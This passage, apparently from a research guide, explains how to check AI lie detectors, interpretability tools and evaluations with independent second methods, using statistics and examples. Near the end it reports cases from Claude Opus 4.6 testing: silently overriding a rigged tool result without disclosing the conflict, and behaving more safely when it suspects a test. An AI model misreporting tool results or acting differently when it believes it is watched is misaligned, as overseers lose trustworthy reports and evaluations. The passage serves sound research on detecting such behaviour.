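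Hui and Walter say it is reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example is less convincing, because both tests measured a reaction in the skin of the arm. Anything other than tuberculosis that causes such a reaction could produce a false positive on both. Testing the culture-confirmed patients could not show whether this happened, because all of them had tuberculosis and so none could be a false positive.

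### Why the method fails between easy and hard cases

Researchers doubt the assumption of equal accuracy when they move a detector from easy cases to hard ones. Without that assumption, each population has its own four error rates, so there are ten unknowns and only six free counts.

Suppose researchers run two lie detectors on 1,000 easy cases, half of them lies, and 1,000 hard cases, a fifth of them lies. Both detectors catch 90% of easy lies but only 60% of hard ones, and both flag 10% of honest replies. Their errors are conditionally independent. The expected counts are:

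| | Both flag | Only the first flags | Only the second flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 410 | 90 | 90 | 410 |
| Hard cases | 80 | 120 | 120 | 680 |

If the researchers assume equal accuracy and solve Hui and Walter's equations, they get the wrong answer for every unknown.

| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of easy lies caught | 90% | 95% |
| Share of hard lies caught | 60% | 95% |
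| False positive rate | 10% | 15% |
| Share of easy cases that are lies | 50% | 44% |
| Share of hard cases that are lies | 20% | 7% |

These estimates reproduce all eight counts exactly, so the researchers could not tell from the data that the estimates are wrong. Each detector misses 40% of the lies among the hard cases, and there are three times as many lies as the researchers think. They would still conclude that their detectors work very well and that few of the hard cases are lies.

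Real judges can lose this much accuracy. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three language models that judged whether AI agents had completed web tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they note that it does not prove that length caused the drop.

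Veterinary researchers, who often use Hui and Walter's method, choose their populations with this problem in mind. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis* compared cattle from New Zealand's two main islands, which were likely to have different infection rates. It used one test for antibodies and another for the bacterium's DNA, so the two tests were unlikely to share errors. AI researchers could look for two groups of target cases that are equally hard but contain different shares of lies. One group might be a model's answers on a subject it has a reason to lie about, and the other its answers on a similar subject where it has none.

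### A third independent method

With three methods, researchers no longer need a second population. The seven unknowns are the share of lies and each detector's true and false positive rates. The detectors can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and because the frequencies of these patterns must sum to one, seven of the frequencies are free to vary. Researchers can therefore estimate all seven unknowns from the hard cases alone, without assuming that the detectors are as accurate there as on easy cases.

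The solution uses the covariance between detectors, which measures how much more often two of them flag the same case than they would if their verdicts were unrelated. If p is the share of lies and J is a detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, then for detectors 1 and 2

covariance₁₂ = p × (1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

The other two pairs give similar equations, and a fourth comes from how often all three detectors flag the same case. In the example above, a third detector with the same accuracy and independent errors would let researchers recover the correct figures for the hard cases: 20% lies, 60% of them caught and 10% false alarms.

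Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extended this approach from yes/no verdicts to the more detailed scores that machine learning systems produce. They tested it on handwritten digits. They built each test image from three pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, which made the three views independent. They then dimmed parts of the test images until the images looked very different from the training images. The method still estimated the classifier's error accurately without labels.

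This experiment shows that the method works when its main assumption is true. Steinhardt and Liang call that assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. Even unrelated methods may violate it, because some cases are harder than others for all of them. Steinhardt and Liang suggest a partial remedy for cases that fall into subtypes, such as different ways to write the digit 4. The errors then only have to be independent within each subtype, but the methods must also distinguish between the subtypes.

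Moderate dependence between judges makes the estimates less accurate but not useless. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error in an estimated success rate rose from about 0.01 to 0.03 as the dependence between three judges increased. But researchers can't tell how dependent the three judges are from their verdicts, so they don't know how large the error is.

If the errors may depend on each other in any way, agreement alone can't show how common lies are. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. Whatever pattern of verdicts a panel produces, it could have produced the same pattern for lies and for honest replies, so every share of lies from 0% to 100% fits the data. Assuming that lies produce at least as many alarms as honest replies doesn't help, because the two could still produce equal numbers.

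Outside evidence about accuracy can narrow the range. If a method flags a share w of cases, catches at least a share a of lies and clears at least a share b of honest replies, then

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ share of lies ≤ w / a

If a detector flags 20% of cases, catches at least 60% of lies and clears at least 85% of honest replies, then between 6% and 33% of the cases are lies. This range is wide, but calculating it doesn't require assuming that errors are independent. Researchers also need only minimum values for the shares of lies caught and honest replies cleared, so they can choose cautious ones.

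### When agreement tracks accuracy on new data

Agreement between classifiers sometimes predicts their accuracy even when they share many errors. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared hundreds of neural networks, mostly image classifiers, on familiar data and on more than 20 kinds of unfamiliar data. For many of these kinds, after a standard rescaling, the networks' accuracy on the new data followed a straight line when plotted against their accuracy on the familiar data. Whenever it did, the rate at which pairs of networks agreed on the new data also followed a line when plotted against their agreement on the familiar data, with almost the same slope and intercept.

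Measuring agreement takes no labels. Researchers can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to convert accuracy on familiar data into a prediction for the new data:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + intercept

where Φ⁻¹ is the rescaling, the inverse of the bell-curve function used earlier. For photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 90% accuracy on clear photographs should therefore have about 81% on foggy ones. The line fitted to the networks' actual accuracy gives about 80%.

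On eight sets of new data where the pattern held, the best version of this method had an average error of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. Using a network's agreement rate directly as an estimate of its accuracy gave errors of 2.6 to 9.0 points. This method is more accurate because it uses the change in agreement between the two kinds of data, so it can allow for the networks' tendency to share errors when that tendency is constant.

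The pattern failed on images of cancer tissue from a new hospital and on wildlife photographs from new cameras, where the average error was about 5 points. The agreement rates did not follow a line either, so researchers could have anticipated the problem. With other types of classifier, including linear models and random forests, the slope for agreement did not match the slope for accuracy. This is a concern for lie detection, where most probes are linear. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) did find the pattern in linear classifiers that used the internal representations of an image model called CLIP. But the pattern appeared in large pretrained models only when researchers carefully chose how the classifiers differed, especially by randomizing the starting weights of their final layer.

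Later work also suggests that agreement can rank classifiers even when the theory behind it does not apply. The original justification for estimating accuracy from agreement required classifiers whose stated confidence matches how often they are right. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested two sets of new data on which this was clearly false, and agreement still ranked the classifiers in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98. A good ranking helps someone choose between detectors but does not show that even the best one is accurate enough.

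In all of these tests, the classifiers' task stayed the same while the images changed. Like other unlabelled data, agreement cannot reveal a reversed signal. If all the probes in a family reversed on the target cases, they would agree as often as before, and the line would predict high accuracy for detectors that were nearly always wrong.

### Separating lying from role play

Two methods can also agree because both measure the wrong thing. Psychologists have long had this problem with personality tests, and *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to check for it. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with a different method of measuring the same trait. It has discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of other traits. To check both, researchers measure at least two traits with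 at least two methods. For example, parents and teachers might each rate children's shyness and intelligence. Parents' and teachers' ratings of shyness should agree with each other more than the teachers' ratings of shyness agree with their ratings of intelligence. Otherwise the teachers' ratings may mostly reflect their general opinion of each child.

Researchers could do the same with lying and role play, which lie detectors may confuse. They would build a probe for each and ask a chain-of-thought judge to score each, then calculate the correlations between the four scores over a set of transcripts. These are invented results:

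| | Probe, lying | Probe, role play | Judge, lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, role play | 0.80 | | |
| Judge, lying | 0.35 | 0.30 | |
| Judge, role play | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The lie probe's scores correlate at 0.35 with the judge's scores for lying, but at 0.80 with the role-play probe's scores. Both probes may be detecting prompts that tell the model to behave unusually. The correlation of 0.35 gives little support for the lie probe, because its scores correlate almost as strongly, at 0.30, with the judge's scores for role play.

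It would be worse if both methods confused lying with role play in the same way. Their scores for lying would then agree closely, which would reassure a researcher who checked only for convergent validity. The researcher could detect the confusion by checking whether the probe's score for lying agreed just as closely with the judge's score for role play.

If every liar in the set of transcripts is also playing a character, the two scores should be highly correlated, and the check is uninformative. The set has to include lies without role play, such as a model's denial of a belief that researchers trained into it, and role play without lies, such as a fictional doctor who gives correct advice.

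### Independent instruments and the experimenters' regress

Philosophers of science have debated how far agreement between instruments justifies belief in something nobody can observe directly. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking discussed small dots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. Biologists could reasonably wonder whether the dots were real or an effect of the microscope. A fluorescence microscope shows the same arrangement of dots, although it forms its image from light the specimen gives off rather than from electrons passing through it. Hacking argued that it would be an absurd coincidence if two unrelated physical processes produced the same false pattern.

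Hacking also described tiny metal grids that people make by drawing a large grid and shrinking it photographically. Because the grid is a known case, seeing the same lines and letters through a microscope that people drew is a good reason to trust the microscope on other specimens of that size.

William Wimsatt warned more generally in a 1981 essay that robustness, his term for a result's support from several independent methods, can be an illusion. Biologists had built many mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits that help a group survive. The models seemed to agree that group selection was a weak force, but they shared simplifying assumptions that favoured this conclusion.

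Hacking's argument is strong because physics explains how each microscope works and where it might go wrong. No comparable theory explains why a probe or a language model judge makes mistakes. The probe uses activations and the judge uses text, but both depend on the same model's behaviour, and an unusual prompt could cause errors in both.

The sociologist Harry Collins raised a deeper objection in *Changing Order* (1985). His main example was Joseph Weber, a physicist who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. They couldn't tell whose detector worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they couldn't know that without a working detector. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress and argued that scientists escape it partly through social negotiation over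 whose work to trust.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied in 1994 that the physicists had better reasons than that. Weber's critics had fed artificial pulses of known energy into their bars to check that the detectors responded. Weber objected that real waves might look different from the pulses, and that his own method of analysis suited real waves better. The critics then tried his method on their data and still found nothing. Weber had also reported that his detector and another group's registered signals at the same time, but the two groups' clocks used different time zones, so the signals were actually about four hours apart.

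Collins answered that calibration with artificial pulses assumes that the pulses resemble real waves closely enough. Researchers make the same assumption when they test a lie detector on planted behaviour. The test is still useful, because a detector that misses artificial pulses has a problem that needs explaining. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a real signal may be different. Franklin's examples suggest that scientists can make progress by checking each possible source of error, even when no single test settles the matter.

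The time-zone mistake also shows that an error in the analysis can make two instruments appear to agree. Weber's two main detectors were about 1,000 km apart, which protected him against local disturbances such as a passing lorry, but not against errors in how he compared the recordings. Researchers who describe two methods as independent should therefore say which sources of error the methods do not share.

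### What disagreement shows

As with two conflicting sets of labels, the error rates of two detectors must add up to at least their rate of disagreement, whether or not their errors are independent. In the earlier example, the two detectors disagreed on 240 of the 1,000 hard cases, so at least one detector was wrong on 12% or more of those cases. An error rate of 10% estimated from the easy cases would therefore be too low for at least one detector on the hard cases.

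Before trusting a detector on new cases, researchers can easily check how often it disagrees with a second detector and compare that rate with what they would expect if both were still as accurate as before. A higher rate is evidence that something has changed, but a similar rate is less informative because the detectors may have started to fail on the same cases.

Cases where the methods disagree are also worth investigating. Steinhardt and Liang point out that a prediction is more likely to be wrong when independent views of a case conflict. Of the 240 disputed cases, 96 (40%) are lies, compared with 20% of all the hard cases. It helps to record which method flagged each case, not just how many did. Chen and colleagues note that two alarms from reliable models are stronger evidence than two from unreliable ones, even though the count is the same. If a probe flags a reply and a judge does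 not, an investigator can look for a cause that would affect only the probe, such as a prompt that mentions deception.

Investigators should also check some of the cases on which the methods agree, because any shared errors are among them. In the example, there are 680 hard cases that neither detector flags, and 32 of them are lies. An investigator who looked only at disagreements would miss all 32. An investigator who checks a random tenth of the 680 should find about three lies, and multiplying by ten gives an estimate of about 30.

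Ameur and colleagues recommend random checks of this kind as the default whenever there is money for human reviewers. Their estimate starts with a prediction for every case and corrects it with the cases that humans have checked:

estimate = average of [prediction + (R / φ) × (human label − prediction)]

R is 1 if a human checked the case and 0 otherwise, and φ is the probability of a check. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, because the investigators choose φ and need no assumptions about the judge's errors. Ameur and colleagues simulated a comparison of four AI agents in which a judge's accuracy varied with the agents' records. When they corrected every agent's score with the same two error rates, one agent's estimated success rate was off by 0.245 on average, and the full ranking was wrong in all 250 runs. With random checks, no agent's average error exceeded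 0.003.

The reviewers have to be able to determine the truth. They usually can when checking whether an agent booked the right flight. For a suspected hidden goal, the best available check may be a long investigation with several tools, and any errors in that investigation will carry over into the estimate.

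## Second methods for checking interpretability tools

Researchers who use an interpretability tool on a commercial model have no planted behaviour to compare the tool's output with, so they need another check. They can run the tool on a network with nothing to find, or change the activations and see whether the model behaves as the tool's description implies. They can also try a second tool on the same activations, or look for evidence elsewhere, such as in the training data. The errors a check can rule out depend largely on what it has in common with the tool.

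### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotion. The scanner divides a brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise and each has a 0.1% chance of passing by luck, about ten will pass.

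*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that tools for studying AI models have a similar problem. It describes an experiment on BERT, an older language model, with random numbers in place of everything it had learned. When this randomized model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal activity still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

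In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that a classifier's decision depends on. Some maps looked just as plausible after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang tested probes by keeping the network unchanged and randomising the labels that the probes learned to predict. For example, one probe might learn to recognise nouns and verbs, while a second learns to predict an arbitrary label assigned to each word. The arbitrary labels have no linguistic meaning, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang judged probes by the gap between the two accuracies, and found that it was small for some popular probes.

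A researcher could run a similar control on the deception probe by replacing "an honest person" and "a deceptive person" in its training prompts with "a tall person" and "a short person". If a probe separates the new prompts equally well, a near-perfect score on the original pair is weak evidence that the probe detects anything about deception.

*The Dead Salmons* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same tool to a trained network and to B randomised copies, then calculate

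p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (1 + B)

If three of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A small p means a random network would rarely do as well. Twenty copies can be enough to reach a p below 0.05, and for most tools the test doesn't require training a new model.

With 100 random copies, the test greatly changed some results. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For grammatical categories such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were statistically distinguishable from the copies.

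A third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M, a small open model. This time the random copies kept the model's original embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% from the last random layer. It did better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and the gap was clear by the end of the network.

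These results are compatible with BERT's layers containing information about sentiment, because much of that information is already in the words and passes through random layers. Comparing a probe with one trained on a random network isolates what training added, because a comparison with random guessing also counts the information that was already in the words.

The best control therefore depends on the question. A model with random layers but the original embeddings shows what the later layers contribute, and a copy saved partway through training can show when something appeared. For a suspected hidden goal, the most useful comparison might be a copy saved just before the training stage suspected of introducing it, if one is available.

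### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models, on several randomised versions, and on a version that replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

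Llama 3.1 70B then wrote an explanation of each feature from texts that activated it. To score an explanation, the researchers marked some tokens in other texts and asked Llama to judge from the explanation whether the marks were right. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the version with noisy embeddings were near chance.

The explanations of features in the random networks may well have been correct. Those features tended to respond to one token or a few, so an explanation such as "the word 'river'" would be accurate for one of them. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which would fit more abstract concepts. The usual score measures whether an explanation predicts when a feature is active, not how abstract the concept is. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring abstractness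 as well.

The problem is worse in some models than in others. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found a clear difference in one-layer models and in models trained on chess games.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. In some versions they set either the features' directions or the patterns that activate them to random values and kept them fixed. In another, they let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, the summary figures for these versions were very close to those for normal autoencoders.

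| Measure | Normal autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of written explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features identify known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at targeted edits of the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version with limited movement still had considerable room to learn. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction can meet this limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This version's success therefore doesn't show that random directions are just as good as learned ones. The versions with fixed parts are a stricter test, and their written explanations also scored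 well.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, so they could check whether autoencoders recovered the right ones. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. These tools would therefore be most likely to miss rare features, such as one that is active only when a model considers a hidden goal.

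A control can also test the judge that scores a tool's output. Szablewski and colleagues estimated the chance level by having the judge for one quirk score models with a different quirk. Many of their logit-lens scores fell below that level. The estimate accounts for errors by the judge and for words that a model uses for unrelated reasons. But it rests on few data points, and two of the three quirks were about food. A model that recommends Italian dishes might produce words that the judge for cake errors counts as relevant, which would make the estimate too high.

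All these controls test for false positives. If a tool passes, researchers have some reason to think it responds to something the model learned, but they still don't know whether its description is right or how much it misses.

### Changing the activations

If a tool's description of a model is right, changing what it describes should change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoder this way on a couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete. The first line ended with "grab it", and at that point the autoencoder's explanation suggested that Claude already planned to end the second line with "rabbit".

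The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match. They converted both explanations back into activations and added the difference to Claude's activations at that one token. When the change was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

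This result is weaker than it looks because the edited explanation contained the word "mouse". Adding the difference may have made Claude more likely to write that word anywhere, whether or not it had a plan.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a better test that avoided this problem. They asked Claude for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude always gave an odd number without that line, but with it nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting difference at a single token of the system prompt. Claude gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random change, and it always answered with a number.

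The edited words did not mention the answer that Claude switched to, so the edit probably affected something that influences the choice. But Claude also gives odd numbers when it knows of no reward, so the edit could have made Claude treat even numbers as penalised, or it could only have disrupted the information about the reward. Researchers could tell these apart by asking for any whole number. If Claude now treats even numbers as penalised, it should choose them less often than it does with no reward line. If the edit only disrupted the information, the two rates should match.

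Successful edits don't prove that a tool has found meaningful features. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, partly random autoencoders were as good as normal ones for targeted edits. An intervention can also work by a route that the model does not normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023. In a toy network like theirs, an input x produces three activations, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and

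output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The network copies its input to its output through h₃. The input is also present in h₁, but h₁ has no effect on the output. The second activation, h₂, could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the input is 3 and a researcher wants the network to act as if the input were 7. The researcher changes the activations only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, so that they match the activations for an input of 7 along that direction. This turns (3, 0, 3) into (5, 2, 3). The output is then 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, as the researcher predicted, although the network normally uses neither h₁ nor h₂ to compute its output.

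A researcher can catch this by removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. For an input of 7, h₂ is 0, and swapping in only that value leaves the output at 3. The original effect came from using the information in h₁ to switch on a normally inactive route.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that that paper's definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would find reasonable. They also argued that the illusions seen in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. The reply makes it hard to reject an explanation just because its direction includes an inactive part. The toy example still shows that finding a direction that controls behaviour is not enough to establish what a model normally uses, and that researchers need to test the parts of a direction separately.

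Interventions can also fail to reveal a feature that the model uses. *The Dead Salmons* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting either component alone doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who deletes one at a time might conclude that the network uses neither. A researcher who keeps only A and deletes the rest will find that A explains the behaviour perfectly, and another researcher will find the same for B.

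More varied interventions resolve the disagreement. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, which the explanation that uses only B does not predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that uses only A. In a large model, though, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish competing explanations, so a failed edit is only moderate evidence against a tool's description, especially when they have tried just one edit at one layer.

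### A second tool on the same activations

Two tools that read the same activations share some of their errors. If a model represents a goal at layer 40 and both tools read layer 20, both may miss it. Some tools are even equivalent at certain layers. Szablewski and colleagues' logit lens and Jacobian lens are identical at a model's last layer, where there are no later changes to correct for, so comparing them there only repeats the same measurement.

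Shared judges are a less obvious problem. Szablewski and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to generate or rewrite training examples, to judge how often each model showed its quirk, and to decide which tokens in the lenses' output were relevant. If Gemini applied an unusual definition of a preference for Italian food, that could affect all three steps. When they checked the behaviour judge against labelled responses, it was right about 99% of the time for cakes and submarines but 89% for Italian food, where it is less clear what counts as a preference.

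Two tools can also share a bias because they were trained on similar tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained their autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text up to each token. Activation oracles are trained to predict nearby tokens. Both methods therefore learn to recover the surrounding text from activations. If both indicate that a model is thinking about Korean history, they may only be picking up the topic of the transcript.

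Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their autoencoder's explanations with features from sparse autoencoders and found generally strong agreement. Yet the explanations contained many false claims about the text, and the rate of false claims did not fall during training. Both can be true because sparse autoencoder features tend to be broad. A feature for Korean history would support a claim that the text mentions a particular Korean king, even if the text never mentions him.

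As a control, researchers could pair each explanation with the features from a different transcript on a similar subject and measure the agreement again. If the mismatched pairs agreed nearly as strongly as the correct ones, the original agreement would be little evidence for any specific claim.

The second half of a natural language autoencoder offers another check because it rebuilds the activation from the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from explanations one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge a single claim reliably. The two halves are also trained together, so they could learn the same mistaken association.

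Two copies of the same tool can give different results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, on Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30% of about 131,000 features. They conclude that a set of features is one useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. If a feature is missing from a second autoencoder, that is therefore weak evidence that it is an artifact of the first.

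TopK autoencoders varied more between runs than an older design did. This is surprising because TopK recovered nearly every direction in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data when all directions were equally common. If TopK also found the true features of real models, separate runs should find the same ones. The artificial case was probably much easier, partly because the autoencoder had exactly as many features as there were true directions.

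### Evidence from outside the activations

A model's written reasoning can influence the output of the tool it is used to check, because activations at each token depend on everything before it. If a model writes "this looks like a test" and a tool then reports suspicion of a test, the tool may only be picking up that sentence. For a fairer check, researchers can read the activations from before the sentence, or delete it and run the model again. If the tool reports a thought that never appears in the reasoning, the report may be wrong, or the model may not have written the thought down. Finding unwritten thoughts is the main reason to use such tools, so this kind of disagreement is weak evidence that the tool is wrong.

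Checking behaviour on related prompts is more useful when a description implies something specific. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on one of Claude's unexpected replies in Russian. The user's English message mentioned vodka, which might have prompted the switch, but Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They also examined five transcripts in which Claude switched to five different languages. The tool's explanations rarely mentioned a foreign language other than the one Claude switched to, so the tool was not naming foreign languages at random.

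The faulty training examples the researchers later found, with translated prompts but untranslated replies, are good evidence because they exist independently of the model's activations. However, a large dataset contains many kinds of error, so someone who searches for a particular one may find it even if it had no effect on the model. Training a copy of the model without those examples would be a stronger test. A failed search would also be inconclusive, since the researchers might have looked for the wrong pattern. Outsiders usually cannot search a commercial model's training data.

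### A rigged calculator and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features among the methods the company used to assess the model's alignment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one case from the pre-release tests in which they compared an internal reading with a second method.

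Claude sometimes ignored a tool's output when the output was surprising. In one test, a user asked it to compute a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its system prompt told it to report results accurately. Someone reading the transcript could suspect Claude of hiding something about the tool.

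The natural language autoencoder suggested a more ordinary explanation, that Claude had already worked out 491 while reading the question and used that answer instead of the tool's result. The autoencoder's explanations also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. The graph included a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active while Claude read the question, before it called the tool. This supported the claim that Claude had calculated the answer in advance.

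The autoencoder suggested that Claude used its own answer instead of the tool's, whereas in the graph Claude drew on both when it wrote its reply, but more strongly on its own. The difference is small, but it affects how developers would fix the behaviour. They need to make Claude take the tool's result into account if it never does, but they may need to teach it to report the conflict if it weighs both answers and prefers its own.

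The graph also does little to show whether Claude meant to mislead the user, which is the most worrying part of the reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think Claude noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive, because the explanations did not mention deception at earlier tokens. That argument depends on how often the autoencoder fails to detect a plan that exists, which this case cannot show. A behavioural test would at least help check the rest of the explanation. If Claude relies on an answer it has already worked out, it should be more likely to report the rigged result when a sum is too hard to do without the tool.

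### Checking for an unstated suspicion of a test

Researchers can check a claim about where a number came from against an attribution graph. It is harder to check whether Claude privately suspects a test, because there is no observable fact to compare the tool's reading with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should make suspicion more or less likely. They compared test transcripts with real use, edited tests to make them more realistic, and steered the model's internal representation of being tested. The autoencoder's measure of suspicion changed as they expected each time, even in transcripts where Claude said almost nothing about a test.

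For each transcript, they took explanations at 50 random tokens of Claude's output and flagged the transcript as suspicious if any of them mentioned a test. This rule could easily produce false alarms. If 0.5% of explanations mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the rule would flag 22% of transcripts. It flagged fewer than 1% of real conversations, which are a useful control, and this implies a mistaken mention in at most about one explanation in 5,000. Among 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it flagged two, both conversations about designing tests.

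The control cannot rule out that recognising a task's format was mistaken for awareness of being tested. One phrase that counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", from a test on SWE-bench Verified. Claude might recognise the format of a well-known set of programming problems without believing that anyone is testing it. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automated grader on 97%. This shows that the grader followed their definition, but not that the definition identifies a belief about being tested.

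Making a test more realistic also changes the text, which could change what the autoencoder describes even if Claude's beliefs stay the same. Steering doesn't change the text, but if researchers add a pattern that represents being tested and then read the activations, the tool may partly detect the pattern they added.

Changes in behaviour are better evidence that the model uses the representation. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card by the blogger thezvi, quotes one such result. When Anthropic suppressed representations of being tested, Claude became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and help with misuse, with limited effects on other tests. The review also says that Claude talked less about being tested after the suppression, without much effect on its unstated awareness, though this varied. That is less consistent with the autoencoder's results, but the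 two may have measured unstated awareness differently.

Anthropic considers two explanations for the change in behaviour. Claude may behave better when it suspects a test, in which case ordinary tests underestimate how often it would help real users with misuse. Or Claude may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, which it would also do with real users. Thezvi remarks that this should not be very hard to test. Researchers could suppress the same representations while Claude answers copies of real harmful requests that it does not seem to take for tests. If it becomes more willing to help with those too, that would support the second explanation. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would show whether the steering had simply weakened Claude's ability to refuse.

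### How to interpret a disagreement

When a second method's result contradicts a tool's, the tool may be wrong, but what the two methods share or leave out often suggests other explanations.

| Tool | Second method | Shared source of error | What a disagreement may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The same probe on a randomised network | Information already present in the words | If only the trained network scores well, training probably added the information |
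| Sparse autoencoder | Another one with different starting weights | Same activations, training text and objective | There are several ways to divide up the activations, and a missing feature may still be real |
| Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Same activations, and identical output at the last layer | Representations change between layers, so one lens may misread an early layer |
| Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder features | Same activations and surrounding text | The explanation contains an invented detail, or the features are too broad or incomplete to support it |
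| Natural language autoencoder | Attribution graph | Same model and prompt | The concept is present but contributes little to this output, or the graph lacks a feature for it |
| Any tool that describes activations | Steering | Often the same layer, and sometimes the same tool to create the change | The model doesn't use the feature, uses it at another layer or has a second route to the same behaviour |
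| Any tool that describes activations | Written reasoning | Later activations depend on the reasoning | The tool invented the thought, or the model did not write it down |
| Any tool that suggests a cause in training | Search of the training data | The researcher's own hypothesis guides both | The cause is elsewhere, or the search missed it |

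## Second methods for checking capability and behaviour evaluations

An evaluation suite works only over a limited range of capability. Beyond that range, it can give different models the same score, just as a working kitchen scale that stops at 5 kg gives the same reading for 10 kg and 20 kg. Researchers usually design a suite for current models, and later models can exceed its range. A stronger model may complete nearly every task, or its score may be affected by faults in tasks that weaker models would have failed anyway. It may also recognise that it is being tested.

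### Few tasks at the top of the range

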